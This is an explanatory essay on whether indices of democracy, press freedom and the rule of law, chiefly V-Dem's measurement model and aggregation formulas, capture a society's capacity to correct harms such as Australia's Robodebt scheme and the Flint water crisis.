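# Measuring a society's capacity to correct its mistakes with democracy, press freedom and rule-of-law indices

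## What correction capacity is and which indices come near it

Governments, companies and public agencies do harm, sometimes on purpose but more often by mistake, and societies differ considerably in how quickly they stop it. Correction capacity is a society's ability to notice a harm, make it public, decide to stop it and enforce that decision against those who benefit from it. Oversight institutions, whose task is to check others' use of power, do much of this work. They include courts, legislatures, auditors, regulators, inspectors general and news organisations.

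Nobody measures correction capacity directly. The nearest substitutes are the indices of democracy, press freedom and the rule of law that universities, non-profit groups and companies publish, mostly once a year. Each reduces a country's institutions to a few numbers, so readers can compare Hungary with Portugal, or Hungary today with Hungary in 2010. Researchers built these indices for other purposes, mainly to study why countries become more or less democratic, and it isn't obvious that they also measure how well a society corrects its mistakes.

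### One harm, followed through four steps

Under this definition, correction takes four steps. Someone has to notice the harm, and people other than the victims and the office responsible have to learn of it. Then a person or body with authority has to decide that the harm will stop, and that decision has to bind people who would rather continue. If one step fails, the harm continues, even if the other three work well.

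Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, is a well-documented example. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the scheme calculated fortnightly earnings from annual tax office income figures and automatically issued welfare debt notices. This averaging could produce debts that people did not owe. If a person earns A$26,000 in six months of work and then spends six months on benefits, earning nothing, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights. That includes the 13 in which the person had no income and properly claimed support, so the person appears to have undeclared earnings and is issued a debt.

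People noticed early. Victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts raised the problem over and over, as the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts. From 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears citizens' challenges to official decisions, questioned the legal basis of the averaging in a series of rulings, as the minister Bill Shorten said in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. (Shorten belonged to the party that had been in opposition while the scheme ran, and was not a neutral narrator.)

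The correction process failed at the publicity stage because the responsible departments did not appeal these rulings to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. According to the royal commission findings reported in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Department of Human Services rejected the tribunal's reasoning and kept averaging, while the Department of Social Services avoided the bad press that would have followed an appeal. Knowledge of the rulings also spread poorly within the government. The manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she had never read a 2017 ruling that the debts were legally unenforceable. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

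The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and it ended in 2020, after more than 500,000 people had fallen victim to it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. In the report's preface, reproduced in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by APRA, the country's financial regulator, Commissioner Catherine Holmes named four oversight bodies that had not hindered the scheme: the ombudsman, the information commissioner, the office that coordinates government legal services and the tribunal. In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government conceded that these checks should have ended the scheme long before the court did.

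About three years passed between the tribunal's first rulings and a ruling that was both public and binding. The lack of publicity does not explain the whole delay, since ministers also heard many public complaints and dismissed them. But half a million people had a legal defence, and most of them had no way to learn about it.

In Flint, Michigan, elected officials lacked the power to decide. The city had switched its drinking water to a river whose water corroded its lead pipes. The city council voted to "do all things necessary" to return to the old supply more than six months before the governor reconnected it in October 2015. PHCPPros' *How Michigan's Bureaucrats Created Flint Water Crisis* explains that the vote was symbolic because the state had put an appointed emergency manager in charge of the city, and he called the idea "incomprehensible" because of its cost. It took two outside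 scientific studies, whistleblowers and a doubling in the number of children with raised blood lead to change the outcome. Fortune (2016) reported that an official task force treated the emergency manager law as a central factor in the crisis. Task force member Chris Kolb said there were no checks on the managers' decisions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Flint report offers damning verdict on state emergency manager law*. Michigan's voters had rejected the law in 2012, but legislators revived it within weeks.

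### Popper's test and the argument from resilience

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the idea its best-known form. He thought political theory since Plato had been stuck on the question of who should rule. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) proposed asking instead how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. In Der Spiegel (1987), he had recognised only two forms of state, those that allow this and those that don't. He thought voters often misjudge, and he valued democracy because it lets people undo a choice after living with the results.

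Popper's criterion is about removing governments, so it is a rather coarse test of correction. Australians re-elected the same coalition in 2016 and 2019 while Robodebt was running. Popper remarked that civil servants are very hard to hold accountable, and Robodebt was largely a failure of civil servants. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* points out another gap, which is that the criterion is little help when the people voted out believe in democracy and their successors do not. Popper answered that no majority, however large, should be entitled to abandon the rule of law that makes dismissal possible, but somebody other than the voters has to uphold that principle.

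*AI as Normal Technology*, a more recent essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), puts much more weight on correction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can put well-founded probabilities on the risks of AI, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. In their view, policies that depend on predicting harm, such as restricting who may have powerful models, therefore rest on guesswork, and they also break down badly if a single safeguard fails. They prefer resilience, a term they take from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who define it as a system's capacity to deal with harm. In practice, this means preparing in advance to limit damage whose exact form nobody can foresee. They sort the measures into four groups, the broadest of which is protecting the foundations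 of democracy, including the free press. Measures in the other groups include technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and a deliberate variety of regulators.

Resilience only works if the institutions that must respond are in working order, and Kapoor and Narayanan more or less say so. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they write that resilience requires a government to legislate, find money, coordinate its agencies, build warning systems and spread information quickly, and they concede that the US federal government is not known for doing these things well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published by that November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe institutions as an important source of stability that nonetheless needs serious reform. This doesn't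 refute the case for resilience but makes it conditional, so anyone who relies on it has a reason to find out whether these institutions still work.

### When the damage falls on the means of repair

Robodebt was a bad failure, but it left Australia's courts as strong as before. A court stopped the scheme, a royal commission exposed its failings, and the government accepted the commission's recommendations at least in principle. Harm to an oversight institution is different because it damages the body that would have corrected the mistake.

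In a simple model, a harm does the same damage every year, and the country's institutions have a probability *p* of stopping it in any given year. The harm then lasts 1/*p* years on average, or four years if *p* is 25%. If someone weakens the courts and the press so that *p* falls to 5%, the average rises to twenty years, both for this harm and for every other harm under way at the time, including the weakening of the courts. As *p* approaches zero, the expected damage grows without limit. Real institutions don't have a constant annual probability of stopping a harm, but the asymmetry doesn't depend on that assumption.

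The political scientist Guillermo O'Donnell (1998), in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, observed that executives who think an election entitles them to govern as they see fit tend to ignore oversight agencies in the short run and to abolish, co-opt or neutralise them in the longer run. When this leads to a substantial decline in democratic institutions or practice, political scientists call it backsliding, or autocratization. They broadly agree that it proceeds in small steps, often at the executive's initiative (Baron, Blair and colleagues 2024, *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*), and individual steps are easy to miss.

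This is why the timing of a measurement matters so much. When a score shows an ordinary harm a year late, people suffer roughly one more year of that harm. A year's delay in showing the capture of a constitutional court may be more serious, because the court might still have been able to strike down the law that captured it during that year. Such damage isn't always permanent. In 2023 Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years remaking the judiciary, but they had to wait for an election, and restoring the courts has been much slower than changing the government.

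### Three forms of accountability

Political scientists rarely speak of correction capacity. Their closest concept is accountability. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova 2020) defines it as actual constraints on a government's use of power, through demands that the government justify its actions and through possible sanctions. The paper divides accountability into types by who imposes the constraints.

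Vertical accountability is the check that citizens exercise through elections and parties. It mostly concerns punishment, because voters can dismiss a government but depend on others to find out what it did. Horizontal accountability comes from other parts of the state, such as courts, legislatures, auditors and ombudsmen. Lührmann and colleagues measure it using experts' answers to questions such as whether the government complies with court rulings and whether the legislature and other state bodies investigate the executive in practice. Diagonal accountability comes from the media and civil society. Journalists can expose misconduct but cannot punish it, so diagonal accountability works only if someone else acts on what they find.

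O'Donnell made a similar point about the state's own watchdogs. He argued that they are rarely effective alone and usually depend on the courts in major cases, so their effectiveness depends on the whole network. He was thinking of the new democracies of the 1990s, mainly in Latin America, but his argument fits Robodebt's four ineffective bodies quite well.

The three forms of accountability can also change at different times. In South Africa's transition from apartheid, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984, with attempts at reform from above. Diagonal accountability followed in 1990, when the government released political prisoners, and vertical accountability reached higher levels only after the 1994 elections.

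Diagonal accountability covers much of the noticing and publicising in the four-step chain. Horizontal accountability can reach every step but is strongest at deciding and enforcing. Vertical accountability enforces at long intervals. The fit is imperfect because Lührmann and colleagues are concerned only with the executive branch of government, whereas a society also has to correct harms by companies.

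### Who publishes the scores

The accountability measures come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), the largest of the projects, which is based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem releases a new dataset every year. Version 16, from 2026, draws on more than 4,200 country experts and contains over 600 indicators and indices for 202 countries and territories, according to V-Dem's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law and limits on the executive.

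Lindberg and Medzihorsky (2020) explain in *Data for Politics* that V-Dem relies on experts because laws and simple counts can mislead. The number of journalists harassed in a year is usually zero in both Sweden and North Korea, but in North Korea this is because nobody publishes anything that would provoke harassment. V-Dem therefore asks experts how likely harassment would be if a journalist criticised the government.

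Freedom House, an American non-profit, has rated countries every year since 1972. Its analysts and outside experts score political rights and civil liberties in practice as well as in law. Each country gets a number from 0 to 100 and a label of free, partly free or not free.

Polity, a project of the Center for Systemic Peace in the United States, rates countries from −10 to +10 on how they choose their executives, what constrains those executives and how open political competition is. Its main annual series runs from 1800 to 2018, so it is more useful for studying history than for tracking the present. Its criteria are also narrow, and Lindberg and Medzihorsky point out that an earlier version rated the United States fully democratic for most of the nineteenth century despite slavery.

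The Economist Intelligence Unit, the research arm of the company that publishes *The Economist*, has produced its Democracy Index since 2006 and now updates it annually. The index scores about 165 countries and two territories from 0 to 10 on elections, the functioning of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties.

Two organisations focus on particular parts of the chain. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation based in Paris, has ranked countries since 2002 and now ranks 180 each year on the political, legal, economic and social conditions for journalism and on journalists' safety. The World Justice Project, a non-profit organisation in Washington, publishes a yearly Rule of Law Index for more than 140 countries, based on surveys of households, lawyers and other specialists. One of its eight headings, constraints on government powers, measures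 horizontal accountability about as closely as any index does.

Unlike the other indices, Bright Line Watch covers only the United States. American political scientists founded it in 2017, and several times a year they ask academic colleagues, and usually a sample of the public, to rate the country's democracy.

An index can stand in for correction capacity only if it measures the right thing, is accurate, and comes out while a court or legislature can still act on it. Robodebt gives some reason to doubt that these indices measure the right thing, because the scheme ran for more than four years in Australia, which the main democracy indices all place among the stronger democracies. Accuracy is also a concern, since most of the scores rest on the judgement of specialists who may share blind spots and moods. The indices usually come out once a year, which makes it hard for them to be timely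 enough.

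## How the scores are produced

V-Dem publishes its questions, its statistical model and its coders' individual answers, so outsiders can trace how a score is produced. Executive oversight is a useful example because it concerns the kind of body that failed to stop Robodebt. V-Dem asks country specialists how likely it is that, if executive officials broke the law or acted unethically, a body outside the legislature, such as an ombudsman or an auditor, would investigate them and issue an unfavourable report. *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) lists five possible answers, numbered from 0 (extremely unlikely) to 4 (certain or nearly certain).

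V-Dem tries to find at least five expert coders for every question in every country and year, and *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 5.1 for the 2026 release. Normally at least three of the five must be nationals or permanent residents of the country, to guard against a purely Western view of it. V-Dem rejects people with close ties to a party, a senior official or a politically affiliated think tank. About three quarters of those it accepts hold a PhD. It keeps their names secret, partly because some of them live under repressive governments and partly because governments have reasons to pressure the people who rate them. The coders work separately, through a web form, and rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 100.

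### Turning five answers into one estimate

Averaging the five answers could mislead, because the numbers 0 to 4 only rank the answers, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. Two coders who agree completely about a country may also disagree about how much oversight counts as "likely", a problem that survey researchers call differential item functioning.

V-Dem therefore treats oversight as a latent variable, a quantity on a continuous scale that nobody can observe directly and that coders perceive with some error. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting model in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. It belongs to a family called item response models, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, and its core is the probability that a coder gives a particular answer:

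$$\Pr(y_{ctr}=k)=\Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k}-z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{\tau_{r,k-1}-z_{ct}}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $c$ is the country, $t$ the period and $r$ the coder.
- $y_{ctr}$ is the answer that coder $r$ gives for country $c$ in period $t$.
- $k$ is an answer's place in the list, counted from the bottom, so $k=1$ is "extremely unlikely" and $k=5$ is "certain or nearly certain".
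- $z_{ct}$ is the true level of oversight, which V-Dem wants to estimate.
- $\tau_{r,k}$ is the point on the scale where coder $r$ switches from answer $k$ to the next one up. The lowest threshold, $\tau_{r,0}$, is minus infinity and the highest, $\tau_{r,5}$, is plus infinity, so every perception falls under some answer.
- $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of the coder's errors. Its inverse, $\beta_r=1/\sigma_r$, is the coder's reliability.
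- $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out below $x$.

The coder perceives the true level plus a random error, and picks the answer whose two thresholds the perceived level falls between.

Suppose the true level of oversight in some country is 1, roughly one standard deviation above the average for all countries and years. One coder answers "likely" or better when she perceives a level above 0.7, while a stricter coder does so only above 1.3. If both make errors with a typical size of 1, the lenient coder answers "likely" or better with probability $\Phi(0.3)$, which is 62%, and the strict one with probability $\Phi(-0.3)$, which is 38%. They differ only in how they use the word "likely", but a plain average would confuse this with disagreement about the country. The size of a coder's errors also matters. With a typical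 error of 0.5, the lenient coder would answer "likely" or better 73% of the time. With a typical error of 4, she would do so 53% of the time, which is close to chance.

V-Dem estimates all these quantities together from patterns of agreement among coders. A coder who keeps rating the same years one level lower than everyone else probably has high thresholds, so V-Dem adjusts for that. A coder whose ratings bear little relation to anyone else's probably makes large errors, so V-Dem gives those ratings less weight. The computation yields 1,800 plausible values of $z$ for each country and period. V-Dem publishes their median as its estimate and the narrowest range that contains 68% of them as the credibility interval.

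Even if the model is correct, about one true value in three lies outside a 68% interval. A 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide. The width also depends on the number of coders. The formulas of Pemstein and colleagues imply a standard deviation of at least 0.41 on the latent scale for five coders with a reliability of 1, and at least 0.5 for three such coders. The interval therefore widens when coders drop out, even if nothing in the country has changed.

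V-Dem also merges any stretch of time in which no coder changes an answer and counts it as a single observation, which keeps the intervals from being too narrow. Most coders probably don't judge 1974 and 1975 separately, and the web form lets them drag one answer across decades. If each year counted as a fresh judgement, five coders who gave a stable country the same mark for sixty years would look extraordinarily reliable. Pemstein and colleagues think merging probably overstates the uncertainty, but they prefer that to understating it.

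The model corrects for differences in how coders use the scale, but it mostly assumes that they have no other systematic bias. If all five coders of a country became more pessimistic in the same year without good reason, they would still agree with one another, so the interval would not reveal the error. Later disputes about the ratings centre on this possibility.

### Making countries comparable

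Most V-Dem coders rate only one country. Comparing answers within a country shows which coders are stricter than others, but it would not show if all of Denmark's coders were strict and all of Ghana's were lenient. To compare the two groups, V-Dem needs coders who rate more than one country, or cases that both groups rate.

Bridge coders provide one link between countries by rating a second country over a long period. V-Dem has 600 to 700 of them, covering an average of 2.5 countries each. About 350 other coders have rated several countries for a short period, mostly a single year. Coppedge and colleagues report that even these ratings were not enough to make the scores fully comparable, and few specialists feel able to judge a country they don't study.

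Since 2015–16, V-Dem has also used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that any coder can rate without special knowledge. A vignette for the oversight question might describe a country whose auditor has criticised two junior ministers in five years but has never touched the president's office. If coders in Denmark answer "unlikely" and coders in Ghana answer "likely", the difference comes from the coders, because they all read the same text. The first batch had 116 vignettes for 31 questions, and V-Dem now has them for almost every question that coders answer. Vignettes don't always work, so V-Dem checks after every round whether coders rank them consistently. In 2018 it replaced the worst-performing fifth or so.

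Some countries still have few connections, and their results depend heavily on the model's starting assumption about each score. Models of this kind usually start every country at the world average. Pemstein and colleagues tried this and got strange results for countries with steady, near-perfect marks. On freedom from political killings, the Dutch estimate fell in 2013–14, the only period in which all the coders agreed that the country was entirely free of them. V-Dem now starts each country from the average of its own coders' raw answers, weighted by their stated confidence, and the model adjusts the estimate from there. As a result, where connections are few, the published score stays near the plain average that the model was supposed to improve on.

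Turnover among coders creates a similar problem over time. A specialist who joins today may compare a government with those of the past twenty years, while a colleague who has rated every year since 1900 has much worse governments in mind. Replacing one with the other could change a country's score even if its institutions had not changed. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked newcomers to also rate 1900, 1925, 1950, 1975 and 2000 so that they consider a longer period, and their ratings have been closer to those of the veterans. For newcomers who joined before 2020, V-Dem adjusts the starting assumption by the average gap between their ratings and the veterans' in the years both groups rated.

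Outsiders can check much of this, because V-Dem also releases the individual ratings and the coders' estimated reliability. The coder-level file listed in V-Dem's *Download the data* (2026) covers 273 indicators.

### From one question to the Liberal Democracy Index

V-Dem then combines the oversight estimate with estimates of whether the legislature investigates the executive in practice, whether it questions officials, and the position of its opposition parties. It uses factor analysis, a technique for extracting what several measures have in common, and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. V-Dem calls this index legislative constraints on the executive, which is slightly misleading because the oversight question is about bodies outside the legislature.

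This step mostly removes the variation that the oversight estimate does not share with the other three. V-Dem (2026) puts this part at 37% of the estimate's variation in its table of how the indices fit together. So if a government brought the ombudsman under its control but left parliament alone, the combined index would reflect only part of the damage.

V-Dem's liberal component is the plain average of three scores. The first is legislative constraints on the executive. The second, judicial constraints on the executive, draws on five indicators of whether courts are independent and whether the government obeys them. The third, equality before the law and individual liberty, draws on ten indicators that range from access to justice to freedom from torture.

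V-Dem then combines it with the Electoral Democracy Index, which has five parts: elected officials, suffrage, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The index is the average of two numbers, the product of the five parts and their weighted average. The weighted average gives elected officials and suffrage an eighth each and the other three parts a quarter each. Government censorship of the media is one of eight indicators of freedom of expression, so V-Dem counts press freedom as part of electoral democracy rather than as a limit on the executive.

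With $P$ for the Electoral Democracy Index and $L$ for the liberal component, Coppedge and colleagues give the Liberal Democracy Index as

$$\text{LDI}=0.25\,P^{1.585}+0.25\,L+0.5\,P^{1.585}L$$

V-Dem chose the exponent so that a country with an electoral score of 0.5 and a perfect liberal component of 1 would score exactly 0.5 overall. Putting those numbers into the formula with an unknown exponent $p$ gives $0.75\times0.5^{p}+0.25=0.5$, so $0.5^{p}$ must be one third and $p$ is about 1.585. The exponent lowers the total for countries with poor elections, however good their courts. The choice is reasonable, but a different reference case would have given a different exponent.

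An invented country shows how the formula behaves. Everyone there can vote and all the important offices are elected, so suffrage and elected officials both score 1. Clean elections, association and expression each score 0.95. The product of the five parts is 0.857 and their weighted average is 0.963, which makes $P$ equal to 0.91. The courts, the legislature and individual liberties each score 0.9, so $L$ is 0.9 as well. Since $0.91^{1.585}$ is 0.861, the country's total is

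$$0.25\times0.861+0.25\times0.9+0.5\times0.861\times0.9=0.83$$

Now the government stops cooperating with parliamentary inquiries and fills the audit office with loyalists, and legislative constraints fall from 0.9 to 0.6. Elections stay exactly as they were. The liberal component slips to 0.8, because two of its three parts have not moved, and the total becomes

$$0.25\times0.861+0.25\times0.8+0.5\times0.861\times0.8=0.76$$

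The legislature's score has dropped by a third and the total by about 8%. If the courts fell to 0.6 too, the total would be 0.69. If $P$ holds steady, a fall in any one of the three liberal parts lowers the Liberal Democracy Index by at most a quarter as much, because the averaging divides the fall by three and the formula then multiplies it by at most 0.75. The effect is weaker still in countries with bad elections. With $P$ at 0.3, the same drop in the legislature's score would lower the total by 0.03.

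Freedom of expression affects the total much more than judicial constraints do. If freedom of expression in the invented country falls by 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, the Electoral Democracy Index drops to 0.68 and the total drops from 0.83 to 0.60. If judicial constraints fall by 0.4 instead, the total drops only to 0.74. Probably no one at V-Dem decided that censorship should count more than twice as heavily as the capture of courts. The difference comes from where each score enters the calculation, and users who read only the total can't see it.

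V-Dem carries the uncertainty through all of these steps. It takes 900 random draws from the plausible values of each part, applies the formula to each draw, and reports the median and the 68% interval of the results.

### Freedom House

For Freedom House's 2026 edition, 134 analysts drafted country reports and proposed scores, drawing on news articles, academic work, reports by non-governmental organisations and their own contacts. They then defended the scores at regional meetings with staff and a panel drawn from 28 outside advisers. The final scores are a consensus, though Freedom House staff make the final decision (Freedom House, 2026).

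Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) uses 25 questions, worth 0 to 4 points each. Ten concern political rights, for a maximum of 40 points, and fifteen concern civil liberties, for a maximum of 60. Analysts can subtract up to 4 points if a government is deliberately changing the ethnic make-up of a territory. Otherwise the total is the sum of the two scores, so the United States received 81, with 32 points for political rights and 49 for civil liberties.

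The elements of a society's capacity to correct its mistakes are spread across this list. Judicial independence and free media each have their own question. The strength of auditors and the protection of whistleblowers come under a question about corruption, and executive dominance over the legislature is one of several considerations under a question about who determines policy. If the invented country had full marks for its courts and the government then took complete control of them, the direct loss would be 4 points out of 100. Analysts would probably also take points off for due process, equal treatment and safeguards against corruption, but even if each of those lost two points, the country would lose only 10 in total.

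Analysts start from last year's score and typically change it only if something happened during the year to justify a change. Freedom House says it occasionally registers gradual change without such an event. The rule protects the scores from analysts' shifting moods, an advantage over asking a new panel every year. But it works better for coups and stolen elections than for a slow loss of independence, in which no single appointment or budget cut seems serious enough to change the score by a whole point.

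Freedom House publishes no uncertainty intervals, and its procedure would make them hard to calculate. V-Dem can estimate a coder's error because its coders answer separately and it keeps every answer. Freedom House agrees on scores in meetings, and the record doesn't show whether the participants all thought a 3 was right or settled on it after an argument. Freedom House does, however, publish written reasons for its score on each question, so a reader who thinks American elections deserve less than full marks can see what the analysts considered and argue with it. V-Dem's coders can leave comments, but the published score is a number with an interval and no explanation.

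### Press freedom and the rule of law

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tallies abuses against journalists and news organisations, and sends a questionnaire to journalists, researchers, academics and human rights defenders. RSF (2022) offered the questionnaire in 23 languages. It combines the two sources into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most free. The tally gives the index a factual basis that V-Dem's press indicators lack, and the questionnaire partly makes up for misleadingly low counts in countries like North Korea.

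The present method dates from 2022. RSF and a panel of experts wrote a new definition of press freedom for it. The Communication Initiative reproduces this definition, which covers journalists' ability to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest without political, economic, legal or social interference. *Press Freedom Index* (2026), from the United Nations' information centre for western Europe (UNRIC), lists the five indicators of the 2026 edition, one for each of these four kinds of interference and one for security.

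The economic part is the most interesting for correction capacity, because a government or a businessman can silence a newspaper with economic pressure, without arresting anyone. RSF's *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026 Methodik* (2026) has 26 economic questions and sub-questions, which cover favouritism in state subsidies, obstacles to founding a news outlet, pressure from advertisers, and owners who use their media to promote or defend their other businesses. Another 22 cover social and cultural pressure, including attacks on journalists because of their sex, class, ethnicity or religion.

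RSF's long series has a break in it. In an older edition reported on by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, lower scores meant more freedom. Europe scored best, with 19.8 points, and the Middle East and North Africa worst, with 50.8. The old scale is easy to reverse, but RSF also changed its definition of press freedom and its questionnaire in 2022. A country's movement between the 2021 and 2022 editions therefore reflects both real events and the new method, and the published totals can't be used to separate them.

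The World Justice Project relies less on specialists than the others do. Its household polls typically reach about a thousand people per country. It converts their answers, and those of lawyers and other specialists, into scores between 0 and 1, averages the scores within each of eight headings, and then averages the eight results. People in households can report reliably on their own experiences, such as a police officer asking for a bribe or a long court case. Most of them have never watched an auditor investigate a minister, so their answers about constraints on government powers probably depend largely on reputation and news coverage. Those constraints are also only one of the eight headings, so averaging reduces their influence on the total score, much as it does in V-Dem's index.

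### Averaging and multiplying

Suppose the government of the invented country takes full control of the courts. The score for judicial constraints falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Elections remain excellent, with $P$ still at 0.91, and the scores for the legislature and individual liberties stay at 0.9. The table shows the country's total before and after this change under five rules for combining the four numbers.

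| Rule | Before capture | After capture | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 0.90 | 0.70 | 22% |
| V-Dem's formula | 0.83 | 0.65 | 22% |
| $P$ times the liberal component | 0.82 | 0.58 | 30% |
| All four multiplied | 0.66 | 0.07 | 89% |
| Lowest of the four | 0.90 | 0.10 | 89% |

V-Dem's formula gives half its weight to a product, but here it gives almost the same result as a plain average, because V-Dem averages the courts with the legislature and individual liberties before multiplying. In that average, the high scores for the legislature and individual liberties make up for the low score of the captured courts. Even a pure product of elections and the liberal component lowers the total by only 30%.

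Coppedge and colleagues defend combining multiplication with averaging. Multiplication fits Giovanni Sartori's view that every defining feature of democracy is necessary, so universal suffrage means little if the count is fraudulent. Averaging fits the view that one feature can partly make up for another. Their example is Switzerland before 1971, where women could not vote in national elections but could organise, protest and read an independent press, freedoms that Italians under Mussolini lacked. Multiplication alone would give a score at or near zero to any country that denied people the vote, however free they were otherwise. Coppedge and colleagues see merit in both views for electoral democracy, so they give the two methods equal weight. For the three liberal parts, they say only that they believe the parts can substitute for one another, and they average them.

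That belief is harder to accept for correction capacity than for democracy in general. A legislature can investigate a captured court's decisions, but it cannot hear an appeal against them, and O'Donnell thought that other watchdogs usually need the courts in the cases that matter most. If correction is a chain of steps, a product or a minimum describes it better than an average. But when one part is close to zero, the total under either rule depends almost entirely on that part, including any error in it. If the coders' estimate for the captured courts moved from 0.1 to 0.2, the product of all four would double, although the change might be only noise.

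The choice of rule for combining the parts usually makes little difference. Coppedge and colleagues compared their Electoral Democracy Index with versions that only add, only multiply or use other weights, and found correlations between 0.94 and 0.99. Countries tend to score well on all the parts of democracy or badly on all of them, so almost any rule puts Norway near the top and Eritrea near the bottom. The rules give more different results when one part falls sharply while the rest stay high, as happens in the early stages of an elected government's attack on its courts. V-Dem publishes the parts separately, and its judicial constraints index would show the invented country's full fall from 0.9 to 0.1.

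## Whether the scores measure the capacity to correct

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people use it to represent. A score can be accurate but measure something else, so the first check is to read the questions it is based on.

### The questions behind each step

The table lists five V-Dem questions, shortened from Coppedge and colleagues, next to the step of correction each fits best.

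| Step | What V-Dem asks | Worst and best answers | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | If executive officials broke the law, would an ombudsman, prosecutor or auditor report against them? | Extremely unlikely; nearly certain | Whether that body can get the records it needs |
| Noticing | Would a legislative body investigate and report against them? | Extremely unlikely; nearly certain | Whether anyone acts on the report |
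| Making public | Does the government try to censor the print or broadcast media? | Directly and routinely; rarely, and officials usually face punishment for it | Whether journalists learn the facts in the first place |
| Deciding | When the high court rules on matters important to the government, how often does it merely follow the government's wishes? | Always; never | Whether the case ever reaches the court |
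| Enforcing | How often does the government comply with important high court decisions it disagrees with? | Never; always | How long it takes to comply |

This measures the capacity to correct mistakes fairly well for an index of democracy. The censorship question covers indirect pressure, such as giving state advertising only to friendly newspapers. Its best answer is partly about correction, because it requires that officials who try to censor the media usually face consequences.

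These questions can still miss a lot, as Robodebt shows. The first question in the table covers only the likelihood of an unfavourable decision or report, and the Australian tribunal issued unfavourable decisions for years. Even a coder who knew everything about the scheme could have answered "certain or nearly certain". V-Dem also asks whether governments comply with courts below the high court, but Coppedge and colleagues tell coders to leave out specialised courts outside the judiciary, and the tribunal belonged to the executive branch. When a court within the judiciary ruled against the scheme, the government complied. Australia could therefore have scored close to full marks on these questions the whole time. The questions capture even less of Flint, because in federal countries those about courts cover only the federal judiciary and the federal government.

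V-Dem's chapters on the legislature, the courts and the media have no questions about whether auditors can see the data they are supposed to audit, or whether regulators have the expertise to understand what they regulate. V-Dem does ask elsewhere whether state jobs go to people with skills or people with connections, but a well-qualified civil service may still have nobody who understands a new financial product. V-Dem also gives a government that obeys a ruling after four years the same mark for compliance as one that obeys within four weeks, although in both Robodebt and Flint much of the damage came from the delay.

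Other indices don't obviously fill these gaps. The Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI), a German project that rates developed democracies, come closer in wording. SGI's *Effective Legislative Investigations* rates whether legislative committees have the capacity to investigate illegal acts by the executive. Norway gets a 10, even though, according to SGI's explanation of the score, the opposition cannot start an investigation without winning a majority vote. The experts presumably thought that the media and independent agencies would make up for this. They may well be right, but that makes the score a judgement about Norway in general more than about its committees.

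### Why one might use them anyway

The scores can track a society's capacity to correct its mistakes without measuring every part of it, if three conditions hold. First, free media, independent courts and competitive elections have to cause governments to correct harms, and not merely exist in the same rich and peaceful countries where corrections happen. Second, specialists have to be able to judge these institutions before a serious harm tests them. Otherwise the score would fall only after the harm had exposed the weakness. Third, high ratings for strong checks must not hide a broken one. If all three conditions hold, a falling score means that a society has become worse at correcting its mistakes, even though nobody has measured any corrections.

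### Newspapers and famine relief

The best-known evidence on causation comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who pointed out in a 1981 lecture that India had not had a famine since independence. He argued that it was unlikely to have one even in years of severe food shortage, because newspapers would report mass starvation and the government would have to respond. China had neither a free press nor competitive elections, and between 16.5 and 29.5 million people died in its famine of 1958 to 1961.

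India and China differed in many ways besides their newspapers, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own. India's own history is a bit more informative. After 1880, British administrators wrote famine codes that set out which warning signs local officials should look for and how they should organise relief. Major famines followed anyway in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. Independent India kept relief rules derived from these codes, and the famines stopped. Democracy and a mass press were new, but self-government was new too, and harvests also grew over the following decades.

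Besley and Burgess (2002), who quote Sen's lecture in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, tested the idea by comparing parts of India with one another. They used data on sixteen major states from 1958 to 1992. Elected state governments run much of the relief, so one can see whether they respond differently to similar disasters. Besley and Burgess estimated this equation:

$$g_{it}=\alpha_i+\beta_t+\delta s_{it}+\gamma s_{it}z_{it}+\varphi z_{it}+u_{it}$$

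Here $g_{it}$ is the relief that state $i$ provided in year $t$, measured either as food distributed through public shops or as spending on disaster relief. The shock $s_{it}$ is food production per person in the first case and flood damage to crops in the second. The variables in $z_{it}$ include newspaper circulation per person, turnout and other characteristics of the state. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs permanent differences between states, $\beta_t$ absorbs whatever affected all of India in a given year, and $u_{it}$ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient of interest, $\gamma$, shows how much more a state reacts to the same shock when its people read more newspapers.

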